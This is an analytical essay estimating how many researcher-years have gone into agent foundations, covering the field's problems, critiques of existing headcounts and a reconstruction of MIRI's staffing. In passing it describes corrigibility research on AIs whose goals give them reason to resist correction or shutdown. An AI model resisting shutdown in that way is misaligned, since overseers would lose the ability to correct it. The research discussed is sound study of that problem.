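# How many researcher-years have been spent on agent foundations?

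## What counts as agent foundations, and what is a researcher-year?

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment, the field that tries to make advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its researchers study what an agent is, how one could reason and choose well while being part of the world it acts in, and how its goals could survive learning and self-modification. They work mostly with mathematics and philosophy and run few experiments. Agent foundations began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. People now also work on it at other organisations, in universities and on their own.

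A field's results are hard to judge without knowing how much work went into them, and both supporters and critics of agent foundations rely on a guess about how much that was. In *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott (2023) consider whether a useful mathematics of agency is within reach. One of them thinks it might be, mainly because "not that many person-hours have gone into trying to do it". Vanessa Kosoy writes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that her research programme's progress has been pretty good "relative to person-hours invested". A hostile commenter on Alex Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025) argues, in effect, that theorising without experiments has failed wherever people have tried it. If a hundred years of one person's work have produced little, that is mild evidence against an approach, but ten thousand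 such years with as little result would be much stronger evidence.

We want to estimate the total research time that people have put into agent foundations since it began at MIRI. This requires deciding which work counts as agent foundations, and then whose work to include.

### The core problems

Standard theories of rational choice place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He interacts with the game only by pressing buttons and seeing pixels, he can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in it can touch him. Emmy, a robot, lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same stuff, she can alter herself, and there may be copies of her. The best formal model of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus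 Hutter. AIXI is an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. It is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. Embedded agency is the problem of finding the kind of theory for Emmy that AIXI provides for Alexei.

The five-and-ten problem shows how this goes wrong in even a trivial case. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants money. It knows its own source code and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it finds a proof that the $5 leads to more money than the $10, it takes the $5; failing that, it takes the $10. Now consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0". Suppose a proof of this sentence exists. Then the agent finds it and takes the $5, which makes the first half true.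 The second half is true as well, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is always true, and the agent does not take the $10. So a proof of the sentence would make the sentence true. The agent can prove that much about itself, and by Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P" can prove P. Given enough time to search, the agent proves the sentence and walks off with $5. Probabilities do not obviously help. An agent certain that it will not do A gives A probability zero, and the chance of any outcome B given A becomes

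$$P(B|A) = \frac{P(B \& A)}{P(A)} = \frac{0}{0}.$$

Demski and Garrabrant are concerned that nobody can yet say what the phrase "what would happen if I did otherwise" means for a reasoner that is part of the world it reasons about, not that a future machine will pass up money in this way.

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows, but that one has not worked out. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the example of the 87,653rd digit of pi. Someone who has not computed it might sensibly give it a 10% chance of being a 7, but the laws of probability do not allow this. They require that a claim be at least as likely as anything that implies it, and if the digit is a 7, that fact follows from anything at all, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and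 colleagues instead treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner passes their test if no trader with limited tolerance for risk can make unlimited profits at those prices using a strategy that a computer can generate in polynomial time (roughly, efficiently). They give an algorithm that passes, and they prove that it learns, among much else, to give late digits of pi about a 10% chance of being a 7. They also call it "ultimately impractical" because it wastes resources, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it does not make decisions.

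Alignment-oriented decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, particularly when others can predict or copy it. The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969 and which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use to introduce their own view in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent can take both a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, or only the opaque one. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the agent would take only that box; otherwise it is empty. Causal decision theorists take both boxes, since nothing they do now can change what is inside, and average about $11,000. Evidential decision theorists, who choose the act that would be the best news, take only the opaque box and average $990,000. But the same reasoning makes them refuse to smoke in an imaginary world where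 smoking is harmless and merely shares a cause with cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who takes one box and smokes. Their agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would turn out best. They argue that this output affects the prediction because a good predictor runs something like the same procedure, much as two working calculators must agree on a sum. It does not affect whether the agent gets cancer, so the agent smokes. Newcomb's problem is more realistic for an AI than for a person, because software can be copied exactly and others may be able to read its code.

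These three areas overlap a good deal. Demski and Garrabrant divide embedded agency into four parts. One is decision theory, and another, on how an agent can model a world larger than itself, includes logical uncertainty. The other two cover how to build a trustworthy successor and how to stop an agent's own components from working against it. A year of work on logical uncertainty counts as one researcher-year on agent foundations, even if it falls under more than one of these headings.

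### Counting people and counting time

Headcount is the number of people involved at a given moment, regardless of how much time each contributes. Full-time equivalent (FTE) is also measured at a given moment but adjusts for time, so two people working half-time count as one FTE. A researcher-year is one person's full-time research for one year, or the same amount of work spread over several people or years. The cumulative total is the sum of all researcher-years over a period.

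An invented example may help. A group begins the year with six people. Three work full-time throughout, two work half-time throughout, and one works full-time but leaves at the end of June. The headcount is six in January and five in December. The FTE figure falls from 5 to 4. The year's work comes to

$$3 + (2 \times 0.5) + 0.5 = 4.5 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

If the remaining five continue unchanged, they add 4 researcher-years the next year, bringing the total to 8.5. Multiplying the opening headcount of six by two years would give 12, which is about 40% too high even though the headcount is accurate.

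This report counts research time in the year people did the work, even if they published it later. In its review of 2018, MIRI likewise credited one result to 2017 because its researchers had produced it that year and written it up later. Research time excludes fundraising, recruiting and running an office, so an organisation's staff is always larger than its research staff.

A researcher-year counts only human time. In a reply to the forum question *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, one researcher reports that an AI coding tool has sped up the group's programming "dramatically". A recent researcher-year may therefore contain more work than an early one, but the two count equally.

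### A narrow, a middle and a wide count

No single boundary will satisfy everybody, so it is better to draw three and keep them apart.

The narrow count covers only paid time on embedded agency, logical uncertainty and alignment-oriented decision theory. It roughly matches what Ammann, Gietelink Oldenziel and MacDermott call "old-school MIRI-type" work, which draws on logic and decision theory.

The middle count adds direct successors, meaning programmes that took up the same questions with other tools. One example is formal work on corrigibility, the problem of getting an AI to accept correction or shutdown when its goals give it a reason to resist. The line between the narrow and middle counts is partly a convention, since corrigibility is already on Demski and Garrabrant's list of open problems. It goes in the middle count because much of the later formal work is about what preferences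 would make an agent willing to be shut down, which one can study without modelling the agent as part of its world.

The wide count adds neighbouring academic theory, unpaid work, workshops, and the research that MIRI has kept private, each discounted to a stated fraction. If a university group spends 20 researcher-years on a related subject and a tenth of that seems relevant, the group adds 2. There is no agreed method for choosing these fractions. One contributor to the discussion of *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues for setting them low because a field branches as it grows, which spreads general progress over more topics and makes it an inefficient way to solve any problem the field is not aiming at. That seems right for problems far from a field's main interests but less convincing for problems close to them, where the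 contributor is also unsure how to model progress.

MIRI's private research should be discounted for another reason: outsiders do not know what it was, because MIRI kept most of the results to itself. In its 2018 review, MIRI described new directions that included "seeking entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", which sounds like agent foundations, and building software systems, which might not be.

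### The disputed cases

It is hard to decide whether Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda belongs in the narrow count. Its stated goal is a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, and it begins with problems in AIXI. No real agent could compute what AIXI computes, and the true world will not be among the hypotheses a real agent can consider. AIXI also describes the universe in terms of its own actions and observations, as if it occupied a privileged place in it. Kosoy cites Demski and Garrabrant as prior work on this last problem. MIRI listed Kosoy as a research associate in 2018 and reported two of her results under a heading from *Embedded Agency*. Together these are strong reasons to include the agenda.

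The case against counting Kosoy's agenda as agent foundations is that its tools and intended product are different. Kosoy wants guarantees like those in statistical learning theory, that a learner will come to act nearly as well as possible in whichever environment it faces. Such guarantees are hard to get when mistakes can be permanent. If one action is ruinous in one possible world and the other action is ruinous in another, the learner can't find out which world it is in without risking ruin. She also wants the theory to support a particular design for an AI that learns its user's values and acts on them. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, lists the agenda separately from agent foundations. The middle count includes the agenda, but the narrow count does not. Moving it would not change the totals much, since it has had only a handful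 of full-time researchers.

John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions also belongs in the middle count. He is looking for a theory of how a mind acquires concepts, how they structure its understanding, and when two minds can translate between their concepts. The argument for putting this work in the core is that Demski and Garrabrant ask for something very similar. Their open problems include how to reason with models at several levels of description, and what an agent should do when it discovers that its goal refers to things that don't actually exist. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *Agent foundations* also suggests abstractions as a way for a mind to think about a world too large to consider in full.

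Caution is needed because the planned use is close to interpretability, the study of what trained neural networks compute internally. According to Arb Research, the hope is to find the concepts inside an AI, inspect them, and perhaps redirect the system's search towards what its users value. Researchers also move freely between agent foundations and natural abstractions. Arb Research lists Sam Eisenstat, whose results MIRI was already reporting in 2018, under both, so his time has to be split by project.

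The Causal Incentives Working Group at Google DeepMind uses diagrams of cause and effect to model agents and their incentives. The case for counting this as agent foundations is that DeepMind's paper "Discovering Agents" proposes a test for which things are agents, which is basic to a theory of agents, and that Arb Research lists the group among the company's safety teams. The essay *Future foundation models are unlikely to cleanly conform to the agent archetype* also groups that paper with *Embedded Agency* and natural abstractions, but it includes ambitious interpretability and "other science of deep learning approaches" in the same group, so the grouping is too loose to settle the question. The main reason to exclude the working group is that its tools come from causal modelling, and it would probably exist in much the same form if MIRI had never published a research agenda. The wide count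 therefore includes it at a light discount.

Hutter's universal AI, the body of theory around AIXI, is harder to place as a whole. It shaped both *Embedded Agency* and Kosoy's agenda. Academics working near this tradition also reached the core problem early. Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), credits Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring with extensive work, in papers from 2011 and 2012, on agents that are part of their environments. But AIXI itself is an agent that stands outside its environment, and Demski and Garrabrant use it as "a bit of a foil". Most of the theory aims to understand general intelligence, regardless of alignment. The wide count therefore includes universal AI, but steeply discounted.

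The narrow count should include the months spent on Cole Wyeth and Hutter's *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The paper examines what happens if AIXI must predict its own actions by the same rules it uses to predict everything else. People had usually assumed, without proof, that this obvious repair fails. The topic is embedded agency on any definition, and Arb Research lists the paper under agent foundations.

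The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, is similarly hard to classify because its work overlaps with research on logical uncertainty. One can estimate how often a trained neural network will produce some extreme output by running it on many sample inputs, but a rare disaster may never turn up in the sample. ARC's researchers look for ways to reason from the network's structure to an estimate at least as accurate as sampling would give. Estimating what a known computation will do without running it in full is reasoning under logical uncertainty almost by definition. Garrabrant and colleagues also cite 2014 work on the subject by Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC. However, ARC studies neural networks, whether or not they are agents, and aims to explain their behaviour. Anyone who later compares agent foundations with interpretability might therefore count ARC on both sides,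 so it is safer to include ARC only in the wide count.

That leaves the philosophers who have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969, most of them with no interest in AI. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on their work, building on Nozick, David Lewis, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and borrowing a central theorem from James Joyce. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), a forerunner of their paper on functional decision theory, cites many articles from *Synthese*, *Erkenntnis* and the *Philosophical Review*. These philosophers would have to count if the question were how much thought functional decision theory draws on.

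But it is hard to know where this would stop. *Logical Induction* owes as much to the founders of modern probability theory, and *Embedded Agency* cites game theorists on what players can learn about one another. If every intellectual ancestor counted in full, the total would mostly measure twentieth-century decision theory, and MIRI's share would be negligible. The narrow and middle counts therefore exclude philosophers of this kind, and the wide count includes only a very small fraction of their time. When a philosopher works on alignment, that time counts like anyone else's. This includes the time spent on Sven Neth's "Off-switching not guaranteed", on whether an AI would let people turn it off, which Arb Research lists under agent foundations.

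### Topic, motive and self-description

Much of the disagreement over these cases comes from applying different tests. One can classify work by what people study, why they study it, or what they call it, and these tests often give different results.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) is about agents that treat their own actions as part of the universe they are predicting and choose by a form of evidential decision theory. Its topic belongs to two core areas of agent foundations. But its purpose is to understand learning in systems of many agents, where the usual separation of agent and environment causes problems. Its authors are therefore counted if work is selected by topic, but not if an alignment motive is required.

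Motive seems the more principled test, but it should be applied to why researchers chose their research programme, not to their reasons for each day's work. A stricter test would exclude the founders. Demski and Garrabrant write that they treat their problems "as an *intellectual puzzle*, and not as an *instrumental strategy*", though they add that curiosity is not their ultimate reason for choosing them. A commenter on the dialogue between Ammann and her colleagues draws a comparison with climate scientists, who often enter the field to reduce the harm from climate change, then spend their days asking how the climate works. It would be silly to exclude them for enjoying that question.

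The easiest test is whether researchers say they do agent foundations, but it is also the least reliable. Altair writes in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that "I'm doing agent foundations", and for an independent researcher with few publications, such a statement may be the best evidence available. Kosoy describes her work as the learning-theoretic agenda, so a search for "agent foundations" could miss her. The label isn't settled either. Gietelink Oldenziel wonders whether the name "Agent Foundations" is "cursed" and suggests "mathematical alignment" as a replacement. Counts that classify researchers by employer can also misclassify people. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives each organisation a single category, so it counts everyone at MIRI under agent foundations, whatever they were working on.

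For the narrow and middle counts, both topic and motive have to fit, and self-description is a clue when there is little other evidence. The wide count is less strict about requiring an alignment motive, but applies a discount to compensate. These rules apply to time rather than people, so a single career can be split between counts. Hutter's months on the embeddedness paper go into the narrow count at full value, and his years on the rest of universal AI go into the wide count at a small fraction.

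## What do existing headcounts of the field report?

Nobody seems to have published a total of researcher-years for agent foundations, but there are two series of estimates of how many people were working on it at particular times. Stephen McAleese counted the staff of AI safety organisations in 2022 and 2025. Since 2023, Arb Research has estimated the FTEs on each research agenda in its annual Shallow Review. Both series were last updated in 2025, so neither covers 2026.

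Multiplying these staff figures by years gives roughly 270 researcher-years, but that total is of very little use because of how McAleese and Arb Research made their estimates.

### Counting by organisation

For *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese made a spreadsheet of organisations that do technical AI safety research. It lists each organisation's founding year, closing year if it has closed, one research category and one estimate of its FTEs. He found the organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then estimated their size from their websites. He listed 70 organisations with an estimated 645 FTEs, of which 620 were at organisations still active in September 2025. In 2022 he had estimated that the technical field had about 300 FTEs. The growth curve he fitted to the older data predicted 484 for 2025, 22% below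 the new estimate of 620.

Four of the 70 organisations are in the category "agent foundations", and three are still open. CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's research group, has 2 FTEs. Dovetail, Alex Altair's group, has 5. Orthogonal, where Tamsin Leake has worked on giving an AI a goal written entirely in mathematics, has 1. Together they have 8 FTEs, or 1.3% of the active total.

The fourth organisation is MIRI, which McAleese lists as having 10 FTEs, founded in 2000 and closed in 2024. MIRI still exists, but it has moved from technical research to policy, and McAleese also lists it among the non-technical organisations, as an advocacy group with 5 FTEs. By his figures, agent foundations fell from 18 FTEs to 8 when MIRI made this move.

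The spreadsheet lists Apart Research (which organises short research sprints) twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Its rows also add up to 649, not 645. These errors hardly affect agent foundations' share of the total, which rises from 1.3% to 1.4% if the larger Apart entry is the mistake.

The omissions are more serious. One commenter, who does technical safety research at a university, objected that McAleese had really counted "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Plenty of safety research happens at places that do not call themselves safety organisations, and some of the people doing it work on nothing else. The commenter granted that not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, but expected the omissions to outweigh this overcount. McAleese agreed that he was using these organisations as a proxy for the field. He said his method would miss, for example,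 a language-model researcher who spends part of the week on alignment, and that he might add an "other" category for such cases.

There is also direct evidence that McAleese overcounted. He listed 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. A researcher there replied that the centre covers a wide range of topics in AI ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of the 25 were relevant to the governance of transformative AI. McAleese answered that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each non-technical organisation and might have guessed too high.

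Both complaints apply to agent foundations, but I think the first matters more for the present-day figure because so much of this work now happens outside organisations. McAleese gives a few individuals their own rows, including Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI. He has no row for John Wentworth or Abram Demski, whose work on natural abstractions and embedded agency belongs in the middle and narrow counts. If each worked full-time, adding them would raise the figure from 8 to 10. Cole Wyeth, lead author of the paper on embeddedness failures in AIXI, has no row either. McAleese counts other relevant time in different categories. He lists the Alignment Research Center's 4 FTEs under "theoretical AI safety research", and the 8 FTEs in the group of Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who works on game theory for AI, under "multi-agent alignment".

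The second complaint matters more for the past, since MIRI's single category has to cover 24 years of varied work.

### Counting by research agenda

Arb Research's reviewers go by research agenda instead of employer, which lets them include independent researchers and groups spread over several institutions. This approach leaves them very little time for each agenda. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the reviewers report spending about an hour on each entry, and in 2025 Arb Research raised this to about two hours. In that time, they have to cover the agenda's aims, critics, funding and publications, as well as the number of people working on it.

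The 2023 edition was less systematic. It included any agenda that its lead author had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on, and it told readers to expect more than ten inaccurate claims. It did not seek out secret work, so it left out the research MIRI was then keeping private. The later editions also use only public information.

The 2025 edition was checked the most. According to *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, the team divided about 70 agendas among its members, then asked ten friends in AI safety to read the draft and 50 technical researchers to look over the parts they knew best. The team does not explain there how it arrived at its FTE figures. Some errors remained. A commenter from AE Studio, a company with an entry in the review, pointed out that the three papers and posts listed in the company's entry had the right links but invented titles.

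These are the entries closest to agent foundations. A dash means the edition has no separate entry, and question marks are the reviewers' own.

| Research agenda | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Learning-theoretic agenda | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | 2? | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Formal work on corrigibility | 3 | 1–10 | 1–10 |
| Dovetail | – | 2 | – |
| Tiling agents | – | – | 1–10 |
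| Agent foundations | – | – | no figure |
| Leake's formal-goal proposal | 3? | 1–10 | – |
| Causal models of agents | 4–8 | 1–10 | – |
| Alignment Research Center theory | no figure | 1–10 | 1–10 |

Only the learning-theoretic agenda has a definite number every year. Each edition covers roughly a year, so the three figures add up to about 8 researcher-years for 2023 to 2025. Kosoy, who was in a position to know, commented on the 2024 and 2025 editions and so had a chance to correct the figures. McAleese's 2 FTEs for CORAL in 2025 are also fairly close to Arb Research's 3.

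The other rows are harder to use. The reviewers changed their figure for natural abstractions from "2?" to "1–10", which is not evidence of growth because the new range includes the old figure. The range is also too wide to be very informative about a field this small. Research on tiling agents, which can modify themselves or build successors without losing their original goals, belongs in the narrow count. Arb Research names only one researcher for it, Demski, and lists four pieces of writing, two of them by other people. One or two FTEs would fit that description, but ten would probably have produced much more.

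The 2025 review has an entry called "Agent foundations" but gives no FTE figure for it in either the text or the online spreadsheet. Using the eight names in the entry as a headcount would count some people twice, because the 2024 review had listed five of them for Dovetail, and Demski and Sam Eisenstat each appear again under another agenda. It would also leave out Wyeth, who wrote or co-wrote four of the ten outputs listed.

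Dovetail shows why even a complete list of names is a bad guide to researcher time. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* lists five names and 2 FTEs for the group, an average of two-fifths of a full-time year per person. The FTE figure is unusually well supported, because Altair commented under the review that "I'd call it 2, averaged throughout 2024". McAleese gives 5 FTEs for 2025, but it is unclear from his spreadsheet how he got that figure. The group could have grown, and Dovetail did run a fellowship around that time. He could also have counted the people on its website, in which case the true FTE figure is lower.

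Even insiders can find it hard to convert headcounts into full-time equivalents. A commenter on the 2023 review estimated that the group using causal models to study agents had "probably 4-8 full-timers", depending on how one counts PhD students' part-time contributions. A reviewer with an hour to spend can hardly be more precise than someone familiar with the group.

The larger gap is in the core of the field. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 edition has an entry for embedded agency or logical uncertainty. The 2024 edition lists "MIRI Agent Foundations" only in its "Graveyard" of inactive projects, with a note that some of its members still work on alignment elsewhere. Some core research appears under other headings. The 2023 entry for Conitzer's laboratory, with 7 FTEs, lists a paper on bounded inductive rationality, a theory of choice for agents that cannot work out everything their knowledge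 implies. This topic falls under logical uncertainty, but the entry does not give the share of the 7 FTEs that went into it.

If one adds up the 2025 entries that belong in the narrow or middle count anyway, the sum is 6 to 33 FTEs, excluding anyone from the blank entry. The learning-theoretic agenda contributes 3, and natural abstractions, tiling agents and formal work on corrigibility contribute between 1 and 10 each. The upper end is surely too high, because Wentworth is named under both natural abstractions and corrigibility and may be counted twice, and three small agendas are unlikely to all be at the top of their range. McAleese's 8 is near the bottom of the range, but it supports a low figure less than it seems to, because 6 of his 8 FTEs are at Dovetail and Orthogonal, which the sum leaves out.

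The two series agree that agent foundations was small in 2025, probably around ten or twenty FTEs on the middle count. They also agree on the growth rate of AI safety as a whole. McAleese fits a rate of 21% a year to technical FTEs, and *Methodology* gives around 20%. Applying that rate to agent foundations would be a mistake, because the largest employer had just left.

### Multiplying staff by years

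McAleese's spreadsheet allows a quick estimate of the cumulative total. For each organisation in the agent foundations category, one can multiply its FTEs by the years from its founding to its closure, or to 2025 if it is still open, and then add up the results.

| Organisation | Period | Years | FTEs | Researcher-years |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MIRI | 2000–2024 | 24 | 10 | 240 |
| CORAL | 2017–2025 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
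| Dovetail | 2022–2025 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Orthogonal | 2023–2025 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | | **273** |

McAleese does not give this total, but any growth curve that uses one staffing figure per organisation implies something like it, because it counts each organisation at its full later size from the year it opened. When a commenter noticed that growth seemed to flatten in 2025, McAleese replied that the year was not over, so organisations founded in its last months were missing, and he did not mention hiring at existing organisations.

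Reading the spreadsheet backwards in this way gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, the only other listed organisations open then, get 10 each. On these figures, agent foundations would have been a fifth of the field.

McAleese's earlier estimate provides another test of the method. The organisations on his 2025 list that were already open in 2022 have 406 FTEs in total, but his 2022 estimate was about 300. Some of the difference comes from organisations he missed in 2022, but some is presumably staff hired since then. If the method can be off by a third over three years, there is little reason to trust it over twenty-four.

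Dovetail's 15 researcher-years are a small example of what goes wrong. Altair's comment on the 2024 review mentions that the name "Dovetail research" had not yet appeared anywhere in public, so the founding year of 2022 can at most mark the start of his own work. Let us be generous, and credit him with full-time research in 2022 and 2023. Add the 2 FTEs he reported for 2024, and McAleese's 5 for the whole of 2025. That comes to

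$$1 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 9 \text{ researcher-years,}$$

which is 40% below the figure in the table. CORAL's 16 could be wrong in either direction. For 2023 to 2025 the Shallow Reviews give the learning-theoretic agenda 8 researcher-years, where a constant 2 FTEs would give 6, but neither series has a figure for the years before that.

These corrections are small compared with MIRI's share, which is 240 of the 273 researcher-years. That share assumes 10 FTEs in every year since 2000, but the figure of 10 comes from the end of MIRI's time as a technical organisation, and in its early years MIRI was much smaller and had other aims. Counting the same 10 FTEs only from 2013 would give 110 researcher-years, and keeping the 2000 start but assuming that staff grew steadily from zero to ten would give 120. These alternatives are meant to show, not as estimates of what MIRI did, how much of the 240 comes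 from an assumption about years for which the spreadsheet contains no evidence.

The 240 figure can't serve as an upper limit either, because MIRI may have had more than ten researchers on agent foundations in some years. The figure of ten comes from the end of its technical work and doesn't cover earlier years. Replacing the 240 would require data on how many researchers MIRI employed each year and what they worked on.

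## How many researcher-years did MIRI contribute?

MIRI probably put between 30 and 70 researcher-years into agent foundations from 2000 to 2026, with a best guess of about 43. This best guess is less than a fifth of the 240 researcher-years you get by multiplying McAleese's figure of ten staff by 24 years. MIRI also spent roughly 48 researcher-years on other research that it mostly kept private. The biggest uncertainty about MIRI's contribution is how much of this private research was also agent foundations.

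MIRI does not seem to have published its research headcount for every year. Its reviews and fundraising appeals give a few totals and name many of the people who joined or left. Headcounts for the other years are inferred, and are least reliable before 2015 and after 2020.

### AI Watch

A list of everyone who has worked at MIRI, with start and end dates, would make most of this inference unnecessary. Issa Rice tried to build such a list for the whole field. Rice's website *AI Watch*, last updated in May 2023, lists 7,982 positions at organisations connected with AI safety. Each entry has fields for a start date, an end date and a subject. If the entries were complete, one could add up how long each person stayed.

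Of the positions, 5,819 (73%) have no end date, 1,237 have no start date, and 7,841 have no subject. The missing end dates are the most serious problem. For example, Ryan Carey joined MIRI in September 2016 to work in a group that had left by the end of 2017, so he can have spent about sixteen months there at most. If his entry had no end date, anyone who assumed he was still there would credit him with more than six and a half years by May 2023.

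The 178 people AI Watch lists under MIRI also can't be used as a research headcount, because they include operations staff, the donor Jed McCaleb, and Stuart Russell, who worked as a professor at Berkeley. AI Watch is more useful for connecting people to research agendas, which helps with 2016.

### Whose time counts

Most of MIRI's researchers count as full-time, but Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky count as half-time. Soares ran MIRI from 2015 to 2023 while also doing research, and he counts as full-time before 2015. Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, also wrote a great deal for general readers. Half is a guess, and the true share probably varied. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that Soares had handed staff management to a colleague so that he could do more research. If the true figure for both men were a quarter or three-quarters from 2015 to 2023, MIRI's total research time would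 fall or rise by 4.5 researcher-years, though much of that time would be outside agent foundations.

Interns count for the months they were present, at half weight because they were still learning. In 2018, MIRI hosted nine of them for about two and a half months each, which comes to

$$9 \times \frac{2.5}{12} \times 0.5 \approx 0.9 \text{ researcher-years.}$$

Some of the interns were mathematicians and others were engineers, so half of their time is counted as agent foundations and half as MIRI's other research. MIRI did not report comparable figures for every year, but interns would change the total much only if there were far more of them in the other years.

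Research associates' work counts as outside MIRI, because including it here would risk counting the same months twice. The associates included Vanessa Kosoy and Stuart Armstrong, whose job was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Work by Alex Appel, a contractor who developed infra-Bayesianism with Kosoy, also counts as outside MIRI. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses one is considering.

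### Before 2013

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which aimed to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. According to MIRI (2024), the founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

Even then it did little technical research. From about 2006 to 2012 it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk and in reasoning well. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an independent chronology, lists projects such as Flare, a programming language for AI that the institute started and then cancelled in 2003; Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality; and the Singularity Summit, a public conference the institute ran annually from 2006.

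Some of the work from these years does belong in the narrow count. Yudkowsky developed timeless decision theory, an ancestor of functional decision theory. *2018 Update* (Soares 2018) lists it among MIRI's main conceptual contributions. It is hard to say how long it took. If Yudkowsky spent a quarter of his time on decision theory and related problems in all 13 years, that makes about 3 researcher-years. A low estimate of 1 covers little beyond timeless decision theory itself, while a high estimate of 8 allows for half of Yudkowsky's time and some help from colleagues.

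### 2013–2016: the first technical team

MIRI made agent foundations its main work in 2013 and published its first research agenda in 2014. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI's research in 2016 and described this agenda as MIRI's primary research focus until then. Nearly all of MIRI's research time up to mid-2016 should therefore count.

One can identify eight MIRI researchers for 2016, including Soares and Yudkowsky. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Annual Review 2016* names Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein as MIRI research fellows. Scott Garrabrant led the work on logical induction. Rice lists Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch, along with Taylor and Yudkowsky, under an agenda that MIRI launched that year. MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017) reports that MIRI hired the eighth, Carey, as an assistant research fellow in September.

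Without Carey, the list has seven people at the start of 2016. This fits what little MIRI disclosed about its growth. In its review of 2015, MIRI reported that it had doubled its core research team that year, so if it had seven researchers at the end of 2015, it had three or four at the end of 2014. MIRI (2017) added that growth slowed in 2016.

The average for 2015 is then a little over five people, or about 4 FTEs after the deduction for Soares and Yudkowsky. The estimates for earlier years are extrapolations. A team that reached three or four people by the end of 2014 might have contributed 2.5 researcher-years that year and 1.5 in 2013. These two figures could easily be wrong by half, but that would change the total by only 2 researcher-years.

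The calculation for 2016 has an extra step because MIRI (2016) announced in August that it would split its time between agent foundations and a new agenda led by Taylor. The new agenda, "Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems", was about aligning AI systems that resemble present-day machine learning. According to MIRI's newsletter for that month, which the Future of Life Institute reposted, half the research team was on each agenda. This agrees with the names, since four of the eight researchers (Taylor, LaVictoire, Critch and Carey) were on the new agenda.

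That leaves six FTEs on agent foundations for the first seven months of 2016, and three for the remaining five:

$$6 \times \frac{7}{12} + 3 \times \frac{5}{12} = 4.75 \text{ researcher-years,}$$

or about 5. The machine-learning agenda stays out of all three counts.

With that agenda removed, nearly everything left belongs in the narrow count. The 2014 agenda included some work on corrigibility and on how an AI could learn human values, which fits better in the middle count. But MIRI filed most of its machine-learning research under those headings, so the amount still mixed in with agent foundations is probably small.

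MIRI's plans are a poor guide to its staffing at this time. In 2016 it hoped to grow slowly and then stay at 13 to 17 researchers, according to MIRI (2017), which replaced that goal with a more ambitious one. At the end of 2016 it had about half that many. It passed 13 two years later, but by then it was hiring different kinds of people to do different work.

### 2017–2020: expansion

The most useful staffing figure comes from MIRI's December 2019 fundraising appeal. MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and that a ninth would start in February 2020, bringing the research team to 20. Subtracting those nine gives 11 researchers at the end of 2017. The 20 includes someone on a six-month trial, so the permanent team was slightly smaller.

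One can check the 11 against the names. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) lists five research hires for the year: Sam Eisenstat, Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Jesse Liptrap and Nick Tarleton. The strategy post from April 2017 adds Marcello Herreshoff. Over the same year, the researchers on the machine-learning agenda moved on to other projects, and MIRI cut back its work on that agenda. Starting from the eight people of 2016, this gives

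$$8 + 6 - 4 = 10.$$

The two methods' results differ by only one person. The lists of hires may be incomplete, and someone could have joined or left without being mentioned.

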